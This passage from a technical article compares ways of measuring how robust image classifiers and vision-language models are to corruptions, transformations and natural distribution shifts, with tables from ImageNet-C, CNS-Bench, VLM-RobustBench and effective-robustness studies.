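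The adversarially trained network scores higher on all three measures, but the average and the tail share include only images that each network classified correctly before the noise. Clean accuracy was 94.9% for the ordinary network and 83.8% for the adversarially trained one. If images that were wrong at first stayed wrong, the ordinary network would lead on both measures over all images, with an average of 92.6% against 83.5% and a tail share of 85.2% against 82.2%, although it has no resistance to an attacker.

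There is a good case for the plain average when changes really are random. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define the "statistically robust risk" as the expected loss over images and random changes to them. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this risk is one minus average transformed accuracy. For diagnosing disease from noisy scans, they prefer a network that is right under 95% of random disturbances to one that no attacker can mislead on 80% of scans but that noise often misleads on the rest. This preference is reasonable if every misdiagnosis does equal harm. But a hospital can't tell from the average whether a second scan would correct an error, because that depends on whether errors recur for the same patients.

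Wang and colleagues also found that one random draw per image is often enough to estimate the risk. A single draw reveals nothing about how the errors are concentrated, but a second does, because

$$V_2=m^2+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a model classifies a given image correctly under a random transformation. If $p$ averages 0.8 across images and the model gets 70% of them right on both of two independent draws, the variance of $p$ is $0.70-0.64=0.06$. The variance would be 0 if $p$ were 0.8 for every image, and 0.16 if the model always got 80% of the images right and always got the rest wrong.

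All these measures still depend on the distribution from which the evaluator samples transformations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) warns that a badly chosen distribution can underestimate the true risk. If nine in ten random blurs are barely visible, a model can fail on every strong blur and still have a failure rate of 10%.

### Gains and losses that cancel

An average over transformations can also hide a trade-off between them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known example. It compares networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. One network was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and another received its images through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. The table shows accuracy in percent for each corruption, averaged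 over five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 83.0 |

The noise-trained and filtered networks have almost identical averages, but they differ by 23 points on impulse noise and by 12 on contrast. Noise training improved the average by 5.6 points over ordinary training but made the network much worse in fog. If the average covered only impulse noise and contrast changes, noise training's gain of 28.8 points on impulse noise and loss of 25.2 on contrast would nearly cancel, and the averages would be 70.1% with noise training and 68.3% with ordinary training.

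Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of spatial frequency. A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes alter. To test this, the researchers added noise at only the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

Frequency is only part of the explanation, though. Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy on the strongest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images have so much of their content there.

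The result is now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2019 the trade-off was avoidable. When the researchers trained a network with AutoAugment, leaving out its brightness and contrast changes, it averaged 86.1% and beat the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Developers now commonly use such varied augmentation. But a new training method can still improve accuracy on one family of transformations and reduce it on another, and the average alone wouldn't show this.

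### Rankings that change with severity

Averaging over transformation strengths can also hide changes in which classifier is more accurate. In Maheshwari's rotation tests, one network was ahead at small angles and another at large ones. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests for such reversals under more realistic changes, such as snow, fog, and cartoon or painting styles.

They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. For each pair of class and change, they trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that moves the output from "a picture of a dog", for example, towards "a picture of a dog in heavy snow". If $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ the additional ones, the model generates images with

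$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

The scale $s$ sets the amount of snow, from none at 0 to a lot at 2.5. Generation gradually refines random noise into an image, and the adapter acts only during the last 75% of the steps. By then the layout is largely fixed, so the same dog stays in roughly the same place as the snow gets heavier.

The researchers trained 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, and used them to make about 192,000 images at six scales, including zero. Strong changes can turn the object into something else, so the researchers used other networks to filter out such images. In a human check, about 1% of the remaining images didn't show the right class.

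They then tested more than 40 classifiers. Under the cartoon style, the ranking of the main network designs stayed the same at every scale. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy at low scales but did worse than the others at high ones. This comparison uses the drop from clean accuracy, which favours models that had less accuracy to lose, but rankings by raw accuracy can also change with scale. Averaged over all 14 changes, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base leads the transformer DeiT3-Large by 93% to 91% at scale 0, ties with it at 85% at scale 2, and trails by 79% to 80% at 2.5. ConvNeXt-Base's overall average is one point higher, which would mislead someone who expects severe conditions such as blizzards. The published figures are rounded, so DeiT3-Large's lead at 2.5 could be very small.

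Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest scale at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style many came at a scale of about 1.5. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a class called "comic book", which is arguably a correct label for a cartoon of a dog. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the cartoon style doesn't fully preserve the label.

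A model's average drop in accuracy doesn't always match its behaviour at a particular scale, so the paper recommends reporting accuracy at several scales instead of combining everything into one metric. The paper still uses a single average to summarise its comparison, which is hard to avoid with 40 models, but it publishes the full results beside it.

Generated images differ from photographs, and Stable Diffusion may change other things when it adds snow, so snow isn't necessarily the cause of every error. The scale also has no physical unit, so fog and graffiti at a scale of 2 aren't equally severe. But the ranking also changed with strength when Dünkel and colleagues applied seven strengths of the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C to ordinary photographs, so the reversals don't depend on generated images.

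### What to report beside the mean

To calculate the standard error, an evaluator needs the full table of right and wrong results, which already contains most of the information the average leaves out. Reporting accuracy under each transformation would reveal a trade-off like the one between noise and fog, and would let readers apply their own weights. For transformations with adjustable strength, a plot of accuracy against severity, starting at zero severity, shows where one model overtakes another and whether each model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

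The lowest per-transformation accuracy is also worth reporting. For the invented models A and B from the earlier comparison, it is 50% and 55%, both under solarisation. It usually occurs under the harshest transformation in the battery, so evaluators should first check that this transformation preserves labels. The lowest accuracy can be higher than worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under every transformation. Model A's five accuracies are compatible with any worst-case accuracy from 0% to 50%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same images. Evaluators can calculate the exact figure from the full table, which shows which images have no errors in their row. The spread of the row means shows whether a model is closer to the even or the split pattern.

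Evaluations should also report accuracy for each class. Han and colleagues found that ordinary networks were much more robust on some classes than on others. A model that averages 80% over ten equally common classes might score 85% on nine of them and 35% on the tenth. That would be unacceptable if the tenth class were pedestrians.

Accuracy estimates for individual classes are imprecise when each class has few images. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so an accuracy of 80% on one class under one transformation has a standard error of 5.7 points. If all 1,000 classes had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 60% by chance. An evaluator who finds a class with low accuracy should therefore test it again on new images before concluding that the model performs poorly on it.

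## Comparison with corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a published test set of images synthetically degraded at fixed severities, which evaluators can download instead of altering images themselves. Researchers average accuracy over its corruptions much as they would over a set of transformations, but the two approaches mostly cover different changes to the images.

### What ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain

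Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every image, or 3.75 million in total. They also provided one extra corruption for each of the four corruption families so that researchers could tune their methods without using the 15 test corruptions.

| Family | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
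|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects found in real photographs. Cameras produce Gaussian noise in dim light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Brightness belongs to the weather family because it varies with daylight. Elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, has no obvious everyday cause.

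The settings are fixed at each severity, but some details, such as the fog pattern, vary randomly from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich made these random draws only once, when they created the files, so everyone who downloads them tests on the same images.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. The main corruptions yield 750,000 images, but the images are so small that testing a network on them takes little compute.

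Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have done so. They permit training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. A custom set of test-time transformations has no such rules unless its creator writes them.

### Corruption accuracy and mean corruption error

Let $A_{c,s}$ be a model's accuracy under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption accuracy is the mean over all 75 combinations:

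$$\text{cAcc}=\frac{1}{15\cdot 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}A_{c,s}.$$

If we count each combination as one transformation, so that $K=75$, this is the formula for average transformed accuracy with equal weights, applied to a different list of transformations. Corruption accuracy therefore has the same weaknesses. It tends to rise with clean accuracy, and it does not show how the errors are spread over images and corruptions.

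Mean corruption error, the main measure in the original paper, uses the error rates $E_{c,s}=1-A_{c,s}$ and divides them by those of AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c.$$

Researchers usually give the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on average across the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a reference model's error because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

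The division also changes how much each corruption counts. Suppose there were only two corruptions, and the reference model got 90% of images wrong under noise and 50% wrong under a brightness change. Reducing the error by one point would then count 1.8 times as much for brightness as for noise. This can reverse a ranking, as with the invented models C and D:

| | Error under noise | Error under brightness change | Mean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
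|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 50% | 30% | 100 |
| Model C | 60% | 30% | 55% | 63.3 |
| Model D | 69% | 23% | 54% | 61.3 |

C has the higher mean accuracy, but D has the lower mean corruption error. A different reference would weight the corruptions differently, so mean corruption errors from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do as the reference, which is true for a single comparison.

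### Coverage, settings and cost

The table compares ImageNet-C with a typical home-made battery.

| | Transformation battery | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Typical changes | flips, rotation, perspective, colour jitter, hue, solarisation, posterisation, Gaussian blur | noise, four kinds of blur, weather, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG |
| Severity | often random within a range | five fixed levels |
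| Test images | each evaluator makes them | the same files for everyone |
| Predictions per model on 50,000 images | 600,000 with twelve transformations | 3.75 million |
| Comparison between papers | needs the same code, settings and seeds | needs the same files and the same measure |

Batteries of test-time transformations and ImageNet-C share little more than brightness and contrast changes. The batteries usually lack noise, weather and compression, while ImageNet-C lacks flips, perspective, solarisation and hue changes. Vertical flips lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 24.6 points in Maheshwari's tests, but they don't affect an ImageNet-C score. Likewise, accuracy on a battery of flips and colour changes doesn't show whether a model fails on grainy pictures.

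The four extra corruptions narrow the gap a little, because they include Gaussian blur and saturation. They can also cause confusion, since some papers average over 15 corruptions and others over all 19.

ImageNet-C is arguably more realistic, but variety probably matters more than realism for unforeseen shifts. An evaluator who has the resources to run both sets of transformations should do so and report a separate average for each.

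Fixed severities let an evaluator plot accuracy against severity and guarantee that every model is tested at the same strengths. Random severities also test the values in between, which is useful for changes such as rotation. With fixed seeds and published code, a randomly transformed test set can be nearly as reproducible as a downloaded one, although different software versions may still change some pixels.

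A benchmark's main advantage is that researchers can compare a new model with years of published results without rerunning the old models. But researchers who keep choosing methods by their ImageNet-C scores will gradually favour methods that suit its 15 corruptions, and the same can happen with newer sets such as LAION-C and the ten corruptions of Mintun and colleagues.

The difference in computing time matters less than it once did. At 1,000 images a second, evaluating a model takes about an hour on ImageNet-C and about ten minutes with a set of twelve transformations.

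### Corruptions that use scene depth

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat grid of pixels. Its fog covers a dog in the foreground about as thickly as the trees far behind it, whereas real fog hides distant things more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made such effects depend on $d$, the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

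$$x'=x\,e^{-\beta d}+L\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $x$ is the original pixel value, $L$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ is its density. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 78% of its original light and one 50 metres away keeps 8%.

Accounting for distance makes other effects more realistic too. A lens focused on the foreground blurs the background, so the amount of blur at each pixel should depend on how far the object is from the plane in focus. When a camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than distant ones. With a full 3D model of the scene, the software can also move the camera or add a lamp.

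ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so a second network has to estimate the distances. Its mistakes can create new flaws, such as fog that stops at the wrong edge. The method also does not change the contents of the scene to suit the weather, such as what people wear in fog. CNS-Bench generates entire pictures, so it can in principle change these too.

### Forty-nine transformations for vision-language models

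A vision-language model takes a picture and a question about it and answers in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven such models on both corruptions, such as noise, weather and JPEG compression, and transformations, such as flips, perspective warps, hue shifts and solarisation.

Of the 49 transformations, 42 have low, middle and high severities, and seven, such as flips and colour inversion, are either on or off, making 133 settings in total. Rotation, for example, is 5, 15 or 30 degrees, and JPEG quality is 80, 50 or 20. The software computes a random seed from each image's position in the dataset, so every model receives the same noise on a given image.

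The eleven models have open weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. Five belong to the Qwen3-VL family, three to InternVL3.5, two to Molmo2 and one to Gemma 3. They are much smaller than today's leading systems, so the losses may differ in size on those systems. The main results cover nine of the models, leaving out two Qwen models that reason at length before answering.

The questions were multiple-choice, with 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can identify what a picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge in subjects from science to art. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on MMBench. The figures for upsampling and elastic distortion are calculated from the published results for each model.

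| Transformation | Severity | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging by interpolation) | high | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion | high | 25.3 |
| Vertical flip | on | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | on | 10.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | low | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | on | 6.9 |
| Solarisation | low | 5.6 |
| Greyscale | on | 3.2 |
| Autocontrast | on | 0.0 |

JPEG compression at its highest severity lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "spatially fragile", meaning that changes that move or resample pixels hurt them more than changes in colour or noise. They suggest that this is because of how most such models divide an image into patches. Seven of the nine transformations in the table, including the most damaging one, are not in ImageNet-C. The other two, frosted-glass blur and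 elastic distortion, are not in most augmentation batteries, so testing with only one of these sets would have missed some of the weaknesses.

Some of the losses probably have other causes. Enlarging a picture doesn't remove anything by itself, so the loss from upsampling may come from a later step, such as cropping or the model's own resizing. Flipping can be an unfair test when a picture contains writing, and MMBench includes questions about pictures that combine text and images. Inverting colours is also unfair when the question is about colour.

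Frosted-glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity. Saxena and colleagues present this as evidence that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty, but the settings suggest a simpler explanation. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and then smooths the result, and the width of the smoothing is the only listed setting that rises with severity. If the amount of swapping stayed the same, wider smoothing would have hidden some of the damage.

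They also counted how often a higher severity reduced accuracy less than a lower one. This happened at least once for 30% of model-transformation pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that sampling can't explain these reversals because the seeds are fixed. Fixing the seeds removes variation due to random noise, but the questions are still a sample. On MMBench, a difference of one question in 869 was enough to count as a reversal, so many of the reversals could be due to chance.

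A plain average would have hidden most of these findings. The published figures imply that the nine models lost only 1.7 to 3.5 points on MMBench on average across all 133 settings, but each lost 26 to 34 points under the worst one. The average also counts a transformation with three severities three times and a flip only once, so it gives little weight to some of the most harmful changes.

Mean corruption error was hardly more informative, because it largely reflects clean error when most transformations barely change accuracy. Saxena and colleagues computed it for MMBench with Gemma 3, the least accurate model, as the reference. The largest Qwen model scored 62.9. Its clean error was 9.3%, which is 63% of Gemma's 14.7%, so one could have predicted the score from the clean results alone. For seven of the eight other models, the mean corruption error was within about five points of the corresponding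 ratio.

The most useful addition is a test without any picture. Removing the picture lowered the models' scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, because the models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. Small losses on MMMU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of robust vision. One small Qwen model was even slightly more accurate on MMMU-Pro with altered pictures than with the originals.

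Saxena and colleagues use the no-picture result to rescale the losses, dividing each by the accuracy that model gains from having the picture. High-severity upsampling removed 65.6% of this gain on MMBench. A pure image classifier doesn't need this adjustment because it can only guess without the image, but evaluations that apply a transformation battery to a vision-language model should include the no-picture test.

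### A scientific claim that relies on corruption accuracy

Researchers also use these averages as evidence about how training works. In *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) questioned the common belief that networks at flat minima perform better on new images. Training adjusts a network's weights to reach a minimum of the loss, a number that measures its mistakes. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they don't.

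The experiments compared a baseline with three kinds of regularisation, which are techniques meant to help a network generalise: data augmentation with random crops and flips; weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero; and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The experiments also tested SAM combined with each of the other two.

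They trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 (an older convolutional design) and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also trained the two convolutional networks on TinyImageNet. They ran each of the six conditions with ten seeds. For each seed, all conditions used the same initial weights and data order, so a difference between conditions is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

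These are the ResNet-18 results for CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten seeds. The drop is calculated from the two accuracies, and the last column is the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of sharpness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Drop (points) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 0.03 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 19.8 | 3.94 |
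| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 19.4 | 5.57 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 13.5 | 0.07 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 13.1 | 0.13 |

The baseline reached the flattest minimum but was almost the least accurate on corrupted images, while the sharpest network was the most accurate. The standard errors are at most 0.3 points, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 13 points. The other networks often showed the same pattern. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, combining augmentation with SAM raised corruption accuracy from 25.9% to 40.3%.

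Augmentation raised clean accuracy by 16.6 points and corruption accuracy by 10.1, so the drop from clean to corrupted images grew from 13.4 points to 19.8. The augmented network is clearly the better one to use on corrupted images, but much of its advantage may come from being better at classification in general. It is less robust than the baseline when robustness is measured by the drop or by the share of clean accuracy retained.

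The VGG-19 results on TinyImageNet are stronger evidence. Augmentation with SAM lowered clean accuracy from 60.4% to 59.4% but raised corruption accuracy from 39.1% to 44.4%, so the gain can't come from higher clean accuracy. The network lost less accuracy under corruption than the baseline even though it was much sharper.

Several other results limit the claim:

- Weight decay alone made ResNet-18 sharper on CIFAR-10 without making it more accurate under corruption.
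- SAM lowered VGG-19's corruption accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.7% to 39.7%, although it increased sharpness.
- The strongest SAM setting gave the sharpest ResNet-18 in that comparison, but its corruption accuracy was only 52.8%, below the baseline.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also had a large effect. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lifted the ResNet-18 baseline from 58.6% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10-C, nearly level with the best regularised network in the table, and made its minimum flatter. Augmentation and SAM together added only 2.7 points to this higher baseline. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore warn against comparing sharpness across different training settings. They present sharp minima as compatible with robustness and leave open whether one causes the other.

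The paper's first version (October 2025) and a later version measure robustness in the same basic way, as mean accuracy over corruptions and severities. The main ResNet-18 scores on CIFAR-10-C are identical in both. The first version's introduction calls this measure "adversarial robustness", which is misleading because no attacker chose the corruptions. The later version adds a formula for corruption accuracy and tests of statistical significance.

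The larger change is that the later version reports corruption accuracy for TinyImageNet, which the first did not. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the published TinyImageNet-C covers only 182 of the 200 classes, so they rebuilt it with all 200, following the original method. On the rebuilt set, augmentation improved ResNet-18's corruption accuracy in all ten matched pairs, while SAM alone and weight decay alone made no significant difference. These scores are not directly comparable with those from papers that used the published files.

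## Does the score predict accuracy on naturally shifted images?

Average accuracy over synthetic changes predicts accuracy on naturally shifted images, but clean accuracy often predicts it just as well. The averages add little to clean accuracy as a predictor for some natural shifts and more for others, mainly those that alter texture or sharpness. The largest comparisons average accuracy over corruptions, as ImageNet-C does, so their results apply only by analogy to averages over flips, colour changes and perspective warps.

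### Five natural test sets

The table lists five test sets of unedited images that share classes with ImageNet, so an ImageNet classifier can take each test without retraining.

| Test set | Contents | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | objects photographed at odd angles and against varied backgrounds | 113 |
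| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 |

*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) both still use all of these sets except ObjectNet.

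*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2 and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on it, even though it looks the least demanding. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) cite a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the new images were selected.

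Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R by searching Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and having crowd workers, then graduate students, check the results. They also added drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two datasets are not independent evidence. Dünkel and colleagues point out that ImageNet-R's images differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as style, so a low score can't be attributed to style alone.

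Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows an unusual pattern because of how the dataset's makers selected the images. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of clean accuracy is associated with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A model's score on this set therefore depends heavily on how the model compares with ResNet-50.

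### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

More accurate models tend to do better on nearly every test, synthetic or natural. A high correlation between two tests may therefore show only that better classifiers score higher on both.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured how well clean accuracy alone predicts accuracy on shifted images in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

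Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above such a line. If $a$ is a model's clean accuracy and $a'$ its accuracy under the shift, then

$$\rho=a'-\beta(a),\qquad \ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)}=w\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}+b,$$

where $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues fit $w$ and $b$ to ordinary models, meaning those trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness.

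The fraction $a/(1-a)$ is the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that $w=1$ and that the shift halves the odds for ordinary models. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so the trend predicts 66.7%. For two invented models, E and F, this gives:

| | Clean accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 66.7% | 71% | +4.3 points |
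| Model F | 90% | 81.8% | 82% | +0.2 points |

F is more accurate than E on both clean and shifted images, but its accuracy on the shifted images is about what its clean accuracy predicts. Only E does better on the shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts.

Effective robustness alone isn't enough to recommend a model. In Taori and colleagues' tests on video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They did better on those frames than their clean accuracy predicted, but adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy too much for this to make up the difference.

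### What 204 models show

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts and dozens of corruptions. They computed each model's effective robustness under every shift. Then they excluded the ordinary models and correlated effective robustness under synthetic shifts with effective robustness under natural ones. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

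| Synthetic change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Greyscale | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that robustness to corruptions explains about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, the testbed includes a VGG-11 and a ResNet-50 trained with added noise, both with a clean accuracy of about 70%. Under corruption, the ResNet's accuracy is 40.7% and the VGG's is 31.7%, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by only 0.4 points (0.3 and −0.1).

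Accuracy under changes in brightness, saturation and blur, which most batteries include, predicts accuracy on naturally shifted images better than the overall average does. But these correlations are less reliable than they appear. The brightness figures come from the published ImageNet-C files, which have extra JPEG compression. When Taori and colleagues applied the same corruption in memory, without that compression, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet.

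Training on colour changes does not produce robustness to natural shifts either. A network trained on saturation changes lost only 1 point of accuracy under them, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it still lost 18 points across neighbouring video frames, compared with 19. Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness to video frames. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest that accuracy on unmodified images had inflated the earlier figures, although their more carefully cleaned videos may also explain some of the difference.

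Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to these discouraging results. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. Size alone wasn't enough, since a network trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

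### The baseline for web-trained models

The advantage of large datasets also depends on which images are used as the clean test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when held-out YFCC pictures were used instead.

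Each group looks robust when the baseline is accuracy on the other group's data, because it scores low there and the trend therefore predicts low accuracy on the shifted images. Shi and colleagues instead predict accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on both clean test sets. Their clearest figures come from CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection of CIFAR-10. On it, 89 networks trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when the baseline was CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but 0.6 points when it also included ImageNet accuracy.

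Comparing transformed accuracy with clean accuracy has the same problem. ImageNet's test photographs already differ somewhat from a web-trained model's training data, which may include blurred and compressed pictures. A small drop from clean to transformed accuracy is therefore hard to interpret.

### Gains that carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether training methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on real images, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on ImageNet-R. They also trained networks on Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ImageNet-C column based on error rates that Mintun and colleagues reported for the same methods.

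| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 36.1 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| Style transfer | 47.6 | 41.5 | 70.1 | 40.7 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 41.1 | 73.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 42.2 | 69.5 | 40.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 59.0 | 46.8 | – | – |

The methods rank in almost the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Clean accuracy on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R differed by less than two points among these networks, so it can't explain the gains. This pattern doesn't hold on French shopfronts, where every network lost 28 to 30 points. DeepAugment did worse than ordinary training in both regions.

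The most direct support for synthetic tests came from a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models and pretraining, also helped on these photographs. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are blurs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claims of Taori and colleagues, but the two groups' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. When Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks to their testbed, the version combined with AugMix had up to 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but the DeepAugment networks had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Both groups therefore find that DeepAugment helps with renditions, and they draw different conclusions largely because they emphasise different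 natural shifts.

The likely reason is that standard networks rely heavily on surface textures such as fur, which paintings, toys and blurred photographs all change. Augmentations that distort texture make a network rely more on other cues. This training helps less on ImageNetV2, because its photographs have ordinary textures, and on ObjectNet, because it changes the angle and the background.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across all the non-ordinary models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R. It rose to 0.76 when they left out adversarially trained networks and those trained on extra data. Corruption tests thus seem fairly good for ranking augmentation methods for use on renditions, but poor for comparing an augmented network with one trained on a billion web images.

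The groups also asked different questions. A few methods can help on both synthetic and natural shifts even when the average correlation between the two is near zero, so finding such methods doesn't make the synthetic score a reliable predictor for a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves found no method that helped consistently across all the shifts they tested.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

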